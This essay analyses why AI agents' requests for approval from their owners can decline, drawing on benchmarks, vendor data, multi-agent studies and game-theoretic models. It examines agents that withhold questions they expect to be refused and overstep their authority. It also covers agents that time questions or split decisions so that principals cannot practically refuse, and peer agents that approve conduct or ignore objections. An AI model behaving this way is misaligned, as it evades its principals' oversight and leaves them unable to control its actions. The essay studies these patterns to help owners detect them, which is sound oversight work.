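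The cause of the drop is unclear from this comparison. In the tasks, the models had to come up with the action themselves, they answered in a different format, and the prompt didn't mention permission. Any of these differences could matter, but the practical risk for owners is the same whatever the cause. Many organizations first have agents propose actions for someone to approve, and later let the agents carry them out without approval. Questions could then fall more than tenfold, as they did with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, even if the model and the kinds of case stay the same. For the same reason, owners can't set a baseline by asking their agents in advance which actions they would check.

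The way principals reply can also affect the count. Whenever a task ended in a question, Pochampally answered with a fixed approval and let the model continue. Of the 227 questions from the eight models with complete runs, 120 were plain requests for permission, and the model went ahead after 117 of them. The other questions offered alternatives, concerned timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for information, and a simple yes often failed to settle them. In 34 of the 227 cases, the model asked another question. If owners replace an approval button with a box for written replies, some of these second questions should disappear, and the escalation rate will fall because the answers have become more useful.

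Format seems to matter much less when the instructions make clear whether the agent should act or ask. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies, such as one that lets an agent reschedule a meeting if all attendees are employees, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. The models acted or asked as the policy required in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and their only errors were six unnecessary questions. Neither showing the proposed action nor changing how the agent could ask a question had a clear effect, although the models were so close to perfect that there was little room for one. The large shifts came from scenarios that left the agent's authority unclear, where owners most need agents to ask.

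It is also hard to say how often an agent should ask in those scenarios. Three computer science students labeled all of them independently and agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.543 on whether to act or hold back and 0.437 on which of the four responses to choose. The models nearly always held back when the user had not requested the action, but in 8 of the 12 such scenarios most of the students would have let the agent act. If an agent stopped asking in these cases, some owners might consider it overreach while others might be relieved.

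Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that an agent pays attention to the right things. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looks for risky words and for phrases suggesting a missing fact. It matched the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, yet it changed its answer in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Because Pochampally wrote the rule with the scenarios in view, its result is a reason for caution about the score but little evidence about the models. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the highest agreement, had a similar weakness. It did not become less likely to act in any of the 12 pairs where the stakes went up.

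Agents can also fail to ask because they never notice that something is missing. When a needed fact was obviously absent from one of Pochampally's scenarios, as when a user asked to move "the final report" and two files had that name, all ten models asked for it every time. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on gaps that become apparent only during the work. It used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information made missing, vague or contradictory. A database task might require the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could question a simulated human, a language model that gave the missing information when asked about one of the gaps.

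Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. Their questions covered 14% to 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 24% to 36% of those in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues selected gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing, so the results exaggerate how much an ordinary organization loses when its agents don't ask. They still show that an agent can handle every obvious gap correctly and miss most of the others.

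The agent's access to information greatly affected how often it asked questions. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and run queries, but only 11% of them when it had just the task description and the means to ask. It had to look at the tables to discover, for example, that several columns might hold the "overall" rating. So if a company restricts its agents' access to records, perhaps for sound security reasons, they may ask far fewer questions because they no longer come across the problems. An owner might instead expect agents who know less to ask more.

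The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models in the test noticed so few gaps that being able to ask hardly changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed gaps, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. It arguably withheld questions in these cases, but the simulated human could only help, so this is different from withholding a question because the agent expects a refusal.

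Finally, the rate can fall because a tool the agents rely on fails. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read its chance of being right from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and decide accordingly. It then made almost no mistakes, even on the movie ratings, which they had left out of the training. When they removed the hint, the model did the same calculation with a made-up figure, typically between 75% and 85%. Figures in that range favor acting if an error is four times as bad as a question, and at that ratio the model now got only 48% to 68% of its decisions right. In an organization whose agents rely on a similar feed of error rates, a broken feed could stop them from asking questions while every calculation still looked correct.

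### A change in the approval system or in its users

Many questions that reach a human come from the software around an agent, which pauses before certain kinds of action until someone approves them. The number of these questions depends on settings that the humans control. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, many through its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

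So experienced users received fewer requests by choice. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the difference may arise because people who trust the agent from the start are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions. In either case, requests for approval can become rarer while humans are still watching. Owners who see their escalation rate fall should check whether they or their staff have turned the requests off.

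A change in the mix of users can also change the overall rate, even if no individual behaves differently. If a company's supervisors are all new and half of them are later replaced by experienced ones, these figures suggest that the share of sessions with full automatic approval would rise from 20% to about 30%. The share falls when many newcomers arrive. In Anthropic's own data, the typical length of a turn barely changed over several months, which Anthropic says it would expect of a fast-growing product whose new users give the agent less freedom. A stable overall rate can likewise hide a fall among long-standing users.

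Claude Code also stops of its own accord to ask questions. On complex tasks it did this more often than humans interrupted it, and on the most demanding tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. An organization that moves its agents to easier work should therefore expect fewer questions. The reasons for stopping, as The Decoder lists them, were mostly unrelated to permission:

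| Why Claude Code stopped to ask | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the agent picked an approach itself, these stops would fall by about a third and its requests for approval would not change. If it stopped requesting approval, the total would fall by only 11%, which an owner could easily miss.

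Humans interrupted agents most often to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agents might have asked for the context and corrections. Where owners volunteer more of this information, their agents will have less reason to ask, and a count of questions alone won't include what the owners volunteered.

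The approval system has changed since that study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, on the company's individual and team plans a classifier now checks each action by default, instead of the user being prompted. Enterprise customers still have to turn this on, and users who had already chosen their own setting keep that setting. Everyone else would have seen approval requests drop on the day of the change, even though they had changed nothing themselves.

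OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a similar feature in the coding agent Codex, in which a second agent reviews eligible approval requests in place of the user. The first agent works under the same restrictions and approval policy as before, and it still requests approval to cross the same boundaries. But because the eligible requests no longer go to a human, the escalation rate falls even if the agent makes just as many requests.

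Gomes and McPeak, writing for the company behind the code editor Cursor, argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them carefully. Their classifier is a small model that reviews an action before it runs and can open files to find out what a command would do. It is more lenient when less is at stake. The company reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats contain at least one interruption. Users often don't see a block, because the agent receives an explanation and finds a safer way to proceed.

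Gomes and McPeak contrast that 7% with the roughly 40% of actions that some business customers previously saw blocked. The 7% is a share of chats, not actions. A chat with fifty actions and one interruption counts as an interrupted chat, but only 2% of its actions were interrupted. The 40% also comes from a few customers, while the 7% covers all chats in the new mode, so the comparison doesn't show that interruptions fell to a sixth. The 4% is more useful for estimating the effect on an escalation rate. If an agent's software used to ask a human about 1,000 actions and now sends them to such a classifier, only the 40 blocked actions could still lead to a question, so the number of questions would fall by at least 96%.

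This is a vendor's account of its own product. The company tested the classifier on 6,122 labeled actions from its own developers' sessions and on invented cases of dangerous behavior, but it doesn't report how many harmful actions got through. The classifier looks mainly for security risks and for actions that don't fit the user's request. A freight company's owners might care just as much about a price cut that insults an old customer, and a reviewer built to protect credentials and production data could well let that through.

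When owners deliberately hand approvals to a classifier, the resulting drop in requests to humans is not evidence against the agents, and the owners should lower their baseline to account for it. They can still track the agents' behavior if the log records every request and who answered it. If it records only the requests that reached a human, they can't tell whether the rate fell because the classifier took over approvals or because the agents changed.

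### Questions that stop at another agent

A manager agent can have the same effect as a classifier, often without anyone intending it. Suppose the freight company's agents used to send their 240 questions a month straight to the owners, and the company then puts a manager agent above them. The agents still ask 240 questions, but the manager answers 180 and forwards 60. The escalation rate drops from 2.4% to 0.6%, as it did over a year in the earlier example, although the agents are as ready to ask as before. If a second manager above the first also forwarded a quarter of what it received, only 15 questions would reach the owners.

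The manager's reply settles the matter for the agent that asked, just as an answer from the owners would. The agent usually can't tell whether the manager passed on something the owners had said, inferred it from an earlier case or guessed. If the agent then applies the same answer to later cases, one guess can prevent a whole series of questions. A manager can also change a question before forwarding it to the owners. Suppose an agent asks for permission to sell a customer's fruit before it spoils. If the manager forwards this as "What price can we get for the fruit today?", the owners receive a request for information and may never learn that they could have refused the sale.

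Shen and colleagues' comparison of organizations with single agents gives some idea of how agents treat one another's doubts. The researchers based ten consulting tasks on conduct that American federal agencies had penalized. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to grow its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The two software tasks were a news recommender that could win more views by promoting misinformation and a hospital treatment policy that could save money by missing cases of sepsis. All the agents in the main experiment ran Claude Opus 4.1. For the consulting tasks, the researchers told the single agent to simulate a discussion among the various roles before it wrote its proposal.

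A language model graded the consulting proposals on business value and ethics, judging ethics by the principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations scored about 0.55 higher than the single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The researchers scored the software tasks without a grader, by running the programs and measuring views, misinformation, costs and missed cases. The gaps on these tasks were smaller, at 0.09 on business and 0.14 on ethics for the news recommender, and 0.16 and 0.15 for the hospital policy.

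One possible explanation for the ethics gap was that single agents refused more often, since a refusal automatically earned a perfect ethics score. Shen and colleagues therefore compared only the proposals that took on the task. The gap shrank only from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. Human raters, who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from an organization, also found the organizations' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, against 0.72 for the single agents.

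One pattern in the transcripts that bears on escalation is that constraints get lost when agents divide the work. In the consultancy, agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without mentioning any. In the news task, single agents built a recommender with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the multi-agent organizations relied on a language model's predictions alone in 37 of 50. A company can therefore reduce the number of novel cases its agents recognize by dividing the work more finely, even if the agents themselves stay the same.

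In the other pattern, somebody did raise a doubt. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from agents with ethical objections and then left those agents off later messages, just as they did with agents that refused to take part. In one run of the software team, an agent devised an evaluation that rewarded misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the request without pointing out the conflict. Reviewers commonly ran the existing tests and signed off. If an agent in such an organization is unsure whether the owners would allow something, a peer's approval may settle the question, and the owners' log will have no record of it.

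That last step is an inference, since Shen and colleagues measured the agents' conduct and did not test whether a manager's answer replaced a human's. The gap in conduct also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics difference almost vanished in the consultancy, falling from 0.48 to 0.05, and in the hospital task, falling from 0.15 to 0.01. In the news task it stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. So owners can't assume that their agents drop constraints or ignore objections, and a better model may fix the problem in one department but not in another.

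Changing the organization chart may not help much either. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and structures ranging from flat to hierarchical, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. But the structure determines how many agents can answer a question before a human sees it. Owners who add a layer of management can expect fewer questions from then on, and they need the agents' internal messages to find out whether the missing questions were answered, reworded or ignored.

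## Why an agent withholds a question it expects to be refused

An escalation rate can fall without any agent trying to avoid an answer, for example when owners replace a model, automate approvals or add a manager. An agent evades only when it does better by acting without asking, judged by whatever standard guides its choices.

Suppose that an agent gains B from carrying out an action. If it asks first, it pays c in time and effort, and with probability r the principals refuse and it gains nothing. If it acts without asking, it gains B for certain, but with probability d somebody finds out and it loses F. An AI agent has no salary to lose, so B and F stand for whatever its training or instructions lead it to pursue or avoid, such as a finished task, a poor evaluation or a reversed transaction. On average, asking is worth (1 − r)B − c and acting unasked is worth B − dF. The agent therefore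 asks only if

rB + c ≤ dF

The left side is what the agent expects to lose by asking, and the right side is what it expects to lose by not asking. If B, c, d and F are the same in every case, whether the agent raises a question depends only on r, and it withholds the questions it most expects the principals to refuse.

With B at 100, c at 2, d at 0.2 and F at 200, the right side is 40, so the agent withholds every question with r above 0.38. If r is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 novel cases, the agent asks about 38 of them, and the principals refuse about 7 (19%). The agent acts without asking in the other 62, where the principals would have refused about 43 times (69%). But the principals see only the 38 questions, and since they approve 81% of them, they could easily conclude that their agents understand them well.

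The exact figures depend on cases being spread evenly across values of r. Suppose instead that questions the principals would probably approve are more common, and the number of cases falls steadily to zero as r goes from 0 to 1. The agent then asks in 62% of cases, and the principals would still have refused 59% of the actions it didn't ask about.

In one version of the freight company's history, the agents recognized 320 novel cases a month throughout the year, but asked about 240 of them in month 1 and only 60 in month 12. With the same B, c and F and an even spread of r, agents would behave this way if their estimate of d had fallen from about 39% to about 10%. The owners may have caused that fall by checking fewer decisions as they came to trust the agents, and one way to test for evasion would be to check more again. With that spread of r, the owners would have refused about 154 of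 the 260 questions withheld in month 12, compared with 70 of the 80 withheld in month 1. If they would have refused only one in ten of the withheld questions, the figure for month 12 would be 26.

Whether the agent asks also depends on what it is penalized for. The inequality applies if the agent loses F whenever an unasked action is discovered, even a harmless one. Many principals would object only to actions they would have refused, which reduces the expected loss from dF to rdF. With the same numbers, that is 40r, which is always less than the 100r the agent expects to lose through refusals, so it never asks. If F is 1,000 instead, the expected loss is 200r, and the agent asks whenever r is at least 2%. Such principals may therefore get no questions or nearly all of them, depending on whether dF is greater than B.

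The agent could also give up on the action, and giving up is worth 0 to it. In the original example, acting unasked is worth 60 on average, so the agent never gives up. But if F applies to every unasked action and d is above 50%, acting unasked has a negative average value. The agent then asks unless r is above 98%, in which case it gives up. Under these conditions, even an agent that cares only about its own gain would take no action that would have been refused, so good conduct under close supervision is little evidence of what the agent will do when supervision relaxes.

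### What a faithful agent does with a predicted no

A faithful agent also stops asking questions when it can predict the answers, but it then obeys the answer it predicts, even if that answer is no. Suppose an error is four times as bad as a question, so a faithful agent asks whenever it is less than 75% sure of the answer. The table compares this agent with the evasive agent from the first example.

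| Chance of refusal the agent expects | Faithful agent | Evasive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Acts without asking | Asks |
| 25% to 38% | Asks | Asks |
| 38% to 75% | Asks | Acts without asking |
| Above 75% | Leaves the action undone | Acts without asking |

Over 100 evenly spread cases, the faithful agent asks 50 questions and the evasive agent asks 38. Slightly different costs could make those numbers equal, but the agents differ greatly in what they do without asking. The faithful agent acts without asking 25 times, and the principals would have refused about 3 of those actions. The evasive agent does so 62 times, and they would have refused 43.

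The bottom row matters most for the diagnosis. Both agents there expect a no and neither asks, so their message logs look the same, and they differ only in whether they take the action. If the freight company's agents no longer ask whether they may sell a stranded customer's fruit, the owners need to check whether the agents still sell it. If the agents have stopped, they have probably learned the answer. The missing questions are a bad sign if the agents still sell the fruit and the owners would have said no.

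The difference between the two agents grows as they get better at predicting their principals' answers, and the evasive agent can serve its principals worse as a result. Suppose both agents predict every answer perfectly, and half the answers are no. The faithful agent then asks nothing and never does anything the principals would have refused. The evasive agent asks only about the 50 actions it knows they will approve, so they say yes to every question they receive. It carries out the other 50 without asking, which raises the number of actions it takes that they would have refused from 43 to 50.

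A faithful agent can also take a forbidden action by mispredicting the principals' answer, so a single such action is weak evidence of evasion. In this example, the faithful agent takes 3 actions that the principals would have refused. If its errors are unbiased, it should also err the other way, and here it leaves undone about 3 actions that they would have approved. But its errors may well be biased, because training that rewards finished tasks could lead an agent to expect approval too often. If it puts the chance of refusal at 20% when it is really 60%, it goes ahead sincerely believing that the principals would agree, and the result for them is the same unauthorized action that an evasive agent would take. More answers from the principals would correct a biased estimate, but they would only help an evasive agent choose which questions to withhold.

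The contrast is also less clear when an agent sincerely believes that its principals are mistaken. Suppose the freight company's agents want to drop a longtime customer whose business loses money. They expect the owners to refuse out of loyalty and regret it later, so they end the contract without asking. They gain nothing for themselves, but they have still withheld a question to avoid the answer, and an agent has a duty to follow lawful instructions even when it disagrees with them. They could have argued their case to the owners, who could then have pointed out anything the agents had overlooked, such as a much larger order the customer was about to place.

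### When a refusal costs the agent nothing

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human's veto over a robot that wants only to benefit her but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act at once without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. She knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot does not. If she is rational, she allows the action only when U is at least 0.

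Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action would benefit her by 100 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 100. Acting at once is worth 20 on average. Waiting is worth 60, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. Even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, waiting is still worth more, at 99 compared with 98. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with any free information, her response can't make the decision worse on average.

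In the first of these examples, the robot expects a refusal with a probability of 40% and asks anyway. The withholding agent would have kept quiet, since its limit was 38%. The robot loses nothing when it is refused, because the human refuses only when the action would have harmed her. The withholding agent loses B with every refusal and gets nothing in return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that treats the human's decision as random, unrelated to whether the action is good for her. If she allows the action with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth pU, and either acting at once or switching off is always at least as good. The withholding agent makes the same calculation with p equal to 1 − r. It treats the principals' refusal as an obstacle and learns nothing from it about what it should do.

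The robot has less reason to ask as it learns. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, asking gains 8.3 on average over acting at once. When the standard deviation shrinks to 50, the gain drops to about 0.4. The theorem assumes that asking has no downside, but if each question subtracted 2 from the result, the robot would ask in the first situation and act in the second. The threshold rule for asking also predicts this healthy decline in questions.

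A worse reason an agent can stop asking is that it doubts the human's judgment. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If a robot is certain that an action is worth 100 and thinks the human would wrongly veto it 10% of the time, asking is worth 90 and acting without asking is worth 100. A robot that is certain what the human wants should therefore defer only if it thinks she never makes such mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

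An agent that has spent a year learning its owners' preferences, and has seen them contradict themselves, may withhold a question with the best intentions. Its confidence in its own judgment could still be misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what a human values may lack a fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

The agent may also know things that its principals don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an agent can then do better by sometimes not asking, even if it shares a rational human's goals and asking is free. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained works on the old version or the new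 one. All four combinations are equally likely, and the human and the agent share these payoffs from running the code:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where a crash is possible, and agree on version 2.0, which earns them 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the agent instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Half of the actions it takes without asking then turn out badly, and the human would have stopped those if she had known what the code was. The agent is still following the best policy for both of them and isn't evading anything by not asking.

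The agent has this excuse only if it is limited to a yes-or-no question. If it could say which code it has, the human could decide with full knowledge, and they would earn 2 on average. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to the human. Language models can usually explain the situation when they ask, so their owners should be reluctant to accept private knowledge as a reason for not asking.

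A partial fix may lead agents to ask less, however. Garber and colleagues prove that the best policy can involve asking less often after the human learns more, the agent learns less, or the agent gets a limited way to send messages. Owners who introduce a short escalation form with room for a single detail can't assume that even faithful agents will ask more questions.

### When more autonomy does not harm the principals

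The off-switch game covers a single decision, while *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of them. At each step, the agent chooses to play (act alone) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The agent's planned action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. The human cannot intervene when the agent plays, so oversight depends on the agent choosing to ask.

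Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which principals can welcome a falling number of questions. If the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation and does no worse by its own standard, the human does no worse either. The theorem needs two conditions:

- The interaction is a Markov potential game. This means that a single shared quantity, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever either player changes its own policy, its own payoff and the potential change by the same amount.
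- The human does not benefit from the questions themselves. Part of the human's payoff lies outside the potential and depends only on the agent's policy. This part must not shrink when the agent stops asking.

If switching from asking to playing leaves the agent no worse off, the potential has not fallen. The change in the human's payoff is the change in the potential plus the change in the part of the payoff outside it. Neither is negative, so the human is no worse off either. The result also holds for a sequence of such switches, provided each is good for the agent and the human's policy stays fixed. An organization that meets these conditions could stop asking about one kind of case after another without harming its principals.

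An evasive agent violates at least one of the conditions. Suppose r is 70%, and the principals gain 100 from an action they would approve and lose 100 from one they would refuse. With the original figures, the agent gains 32 on average by withholding the question. If answering it takes 2 units of the principals' time, they get 28 on average when the agent asks and −40 when it doesn't. Withholding therefore benefits the agent and harms the principals, which couldn't happen if all the conditions held. Owners who value control for its own sake may violate the second condition even when the agent means well.

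Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as something to design for. The simplest way to meet them is to give the agent and the human the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They also analyze an arrangement in which the human can only approve the action or shut the agent down. The second condition then holds if the human values the agent's planned actions at least as highly as the agent does. Agents have most reason to withhold questions when they value an action more than their principals do.

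Small differences in reward can add up over many decisions. Suppose the agent and the human share most of their reward, but each also has a private part of at most 1 unit per decision, and rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step into the future. Under Overman and Bayati's bound, a switch that benefits the agent could then reduce the human's total reward by up to 400 units. The actual loss could be far smaller, but a bound this loose gives the human little assurance.

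Their experiments show that the intended behavior is learnable. In a simple grid world, the researchers added lava to efficient routes that an agent had already learned. The agent and a simulated human then learned when to ask and when to oversee. They went from asking and overseeing about half the time to 28.2% of the time, while the rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero.

In the other experiment, Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios in which language models use tools on vague instructions, such as a request to place a first trade that doesn't specify an amount. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. But a language model also played the human, and both models were trained on the same score, which penalized unsafe actions. The results show that agents can learn to ask selectively when their incentives match their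 principals', but they don't show how agents behave when the incentives differ.

### Silence with an innocent explanation

Principals who receive no question have to decide what the silence means. Investors face a similar problem when a manager discloses nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. If investors know that managers have such information, the firms with the best news publish it, and investors assume that the silent ones are worse than average. The best of the remaining firms then gain by publishing too, and this continues until only the firm with the worst news has nothing to gain by publishing. In Dye's model the process stops early, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has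 nothing to disclose.

In a simple version, a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and investors think there is a 75% chance that the manager knows it. Investors then value a firm that publishes nothing at 33, so the manager publishes values above 33 and withholds lower ones. If investors think the chance is 99%, they value a firm that publishes nothing at only 9, and the manager withholds only values below 9.

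An agent that doesn't ask a question may have met no novel case, failed to recognize one, or correctly predicted the answer. These innocent explanations become more common as the organization improves, which makes an evasive agent harder to detect among competent ones. In every version of the freight company's history, its owners hear nothing about 9,940 decisions in month 12. If novel cases have become rarer, the agents withheld questions about 20 of those decisions. If the agents are withholding more, they withheld questions about 260. Even then, more than 97% of the decisions the owners don't hear about involved no withheld question.

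An agent may withhold less when its principals can learn about a problem from other sources. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. If the freight company's owners read about a port strike in the newspaper and their agents have asked nothing about stranded cargo, the owners have reason to ask about it. They would have no such reason to ask about a contract clause that only the agents have seen.

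The comparison is limited because principals may not distrust silence as investors do. Investors pay less for a silent firm, which pushes managers to speak. Principals who treat every drop in questions as a sign of progress give evasive agents another reason to keep quiet.

### Why taxpayers seldom ask in advance

Taxpayers in many countries can ask the authorities for an advance ruling on how they would treat a planned transaction. According to *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004), a note from the IMF's legal department, they usually do so to gain certainty about their tax. Although tax law is often unclear, Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, finds that American taxpayers rarely request these rulings, and argues that the strategic disadvantages of applying usually outweigh the advantages. The paper applies the same reasoning to advance pricing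 agreements, which settle in advance how a multinational company will price transactions between its own subsidiaries.

The withholding inequality is one version of this calculation. Suppose a taxpayer can save 100 by claiming a deduction that may be illegal. If it is illegal, an auditor has a 5% chance of discovering it, and the taxpayer would then have to repay the 100 plus a penalty of 20. Claiming an illegal deduction without asking therefore costs 6 on average, while asking about it first costs the full 100. The taxpayer never gains by asking, however likely a refusal is. Only a taxpayer who values certainty for another reason, such as a large merger that depends on the answer, would ask.

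Taxpayers may therefore request few rulings even when many of them are unsure about the law. Givati's explanation isn't settled, since the campaign group Tax Justice Network calls the research on whether rulings provide certainty somewhat mixed. A taxpayer may also legitimately pursue its own interest against the tax authority and usually has no duty to ask, whereas an agent acts on its principals' behalf and must ask when its authority runs out, even if the answer will be unwelcome. The two cases share only the incentive, which can suppress questions even where the rules invite them and people have plenty to ask about.

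### What agents did when they could ask

None of these models establishes that AI agents withhold questions because they expect a refusal. AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure how often agents overstep, comes closer because its simulated user was always available to refuse a forbidden proposal. If an agent proposed a permitted step and a forbidden one in the same message, the script required the user to refuse the forbidden part. The user never warned the agent in advance, and the agent could always complete the task without overstepping. Even so, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't.

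The agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in those runs, after adjusting for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the field of the task. The difference is therefore less likely to be due only to a careful model or an easy field. But tasks within a field still differ, and an agent may ask more and overstep less because something in the task makes the limits of its authority obvious.

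The timing of the questions is a more serious problem for a causal reading. Zhang and colleagues counted a question as a consultation if it came before the agent completed the task, even if the agent had already overstepped. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, every question came after the first unauthorized action, when a refusal could no longer prevent it.

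The agents overstepped in 4.9% of the runs where a question came before any overstepping and in 25.2% of the rest, but some of this gap would appear even if questions had no effect. An agent that oversteps in its first action has had no time to ask a question, while an agent that behaves well has the whole run to ask one.

The results for each model also show that asking more doesn't always go with better conduct:

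| Model and reasoning effort | Runs with a consultation | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 36% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 51% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 40% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 51% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 9% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 8% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3, low | 26% | 24.1% |
| GLM 5.3, high | 34% | 23.2% |

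With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both consulted the user more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority less often and Claude Sonnet 5 did so more often. At high effort, the two models consulted the user equally often but differed by almost six points in how often they exceeded their authority. An owner who took the increase in Claude Sonnet 5's questions as a sign of better conduct would have been wrong.

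Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real principals before anyone concludes from the association that asking helps. Their simulated user had fixed intentions and was always available. Real owners change their minds, tire of confirming things and may answer differently depending on how an agent frames the request.

The experiment provides even less evidence about motive, because an agent that didn't ask may not have noticed there was a question. Many of the tasks made the question easy to miss, for example through a vague assignment, an expired instruction that still seemed to apply, or so much material that an early limit got lost. In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures like these and in 17.6% of runs where somebody had planted malicious instructions. Under one of the ordinary pressures, the agent does have something to gain by overstepping,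 because an unauthorized shortcut takes fewer steps than the permitted route. But an agent that takes the shortcut could be evading a refusal or wrongly assuming that the user wouldn't mind.

The agents also faced little penalty for acting without permission. If an agent admitted to an unauthorized action, the user told it to stop and finish the task. With F close to zero, an agent that followed the withholding inequality would never have asked for permission. The agents did contact the user in almost a third of runs, although some of those questions may have been requests for information, which help an agent finish its task. Training may have given the models a habit of asking that doesn't depend on the immediate penalty, but the experiment can't establish that either.

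The agents also didn't have much opportunity to learn what the user would refuse. Each run was limited to 35 turns and had a five-minute deadline, and the user raised objections only after the agent proposed something. To test for a motive, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary whether the agent expects a refusal. They could give some agents a history in which the principal approved similar proposals, and others a history in which the principal refused them. A faithful agent with a history of refusals should stop asking and also stop taking the action. If agents with that history stop asking but still take the action, while agents with a history of approvals keep asking, an expected refusal explains the silence much better than a failure to notice the question.

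## When the timing of questions is a warning sign

An agent that expects a refusal can time its question so that the principals are unlikely to refuse, such as when the work is too far along to stop, when a deadline is close, or when the owner who usually objects is away. It can also divide a large matter into parts too small to need approval. Delaying a question or choosing who answers it doesn't change the number of questions, and splitting a matter removes too few to notice easily. The escalation rate can therefore stay at its baseline while the principals lose control of the decisions they care about most.

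### Asking when a refusal has become expensive

Suppose the freight company's agents want to move its refrigerated loads to a new subcontractor that the owners distrust. In thousands of dollars, the expected harm from going ahead, H, is 50. The stopping cost, S, is what the owners would lose by calling the plan off. It is 10 in week 1, when the agents have paid only a small deposit. By week 4 they have given the old carrier notice and committed to a fleet of trucks, and S is 60. Owners who weigh only the costs still to come refuse only if

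H > S(t)

If the agents ask in week 1, the owners would lose 10 by refusing and avoid a harm of 50, so they refuse. If the agents ask in week 4, the owners would lose 60 by refusing and avoid the same harm, so they approve. Both decisions are reasonable when made, but asking in week 4 leaves the owners losing 50 instead of 10. If the loss from stopping rises evenly, it passes 50 shortly after week 3, and the agents can expect approval from then on.

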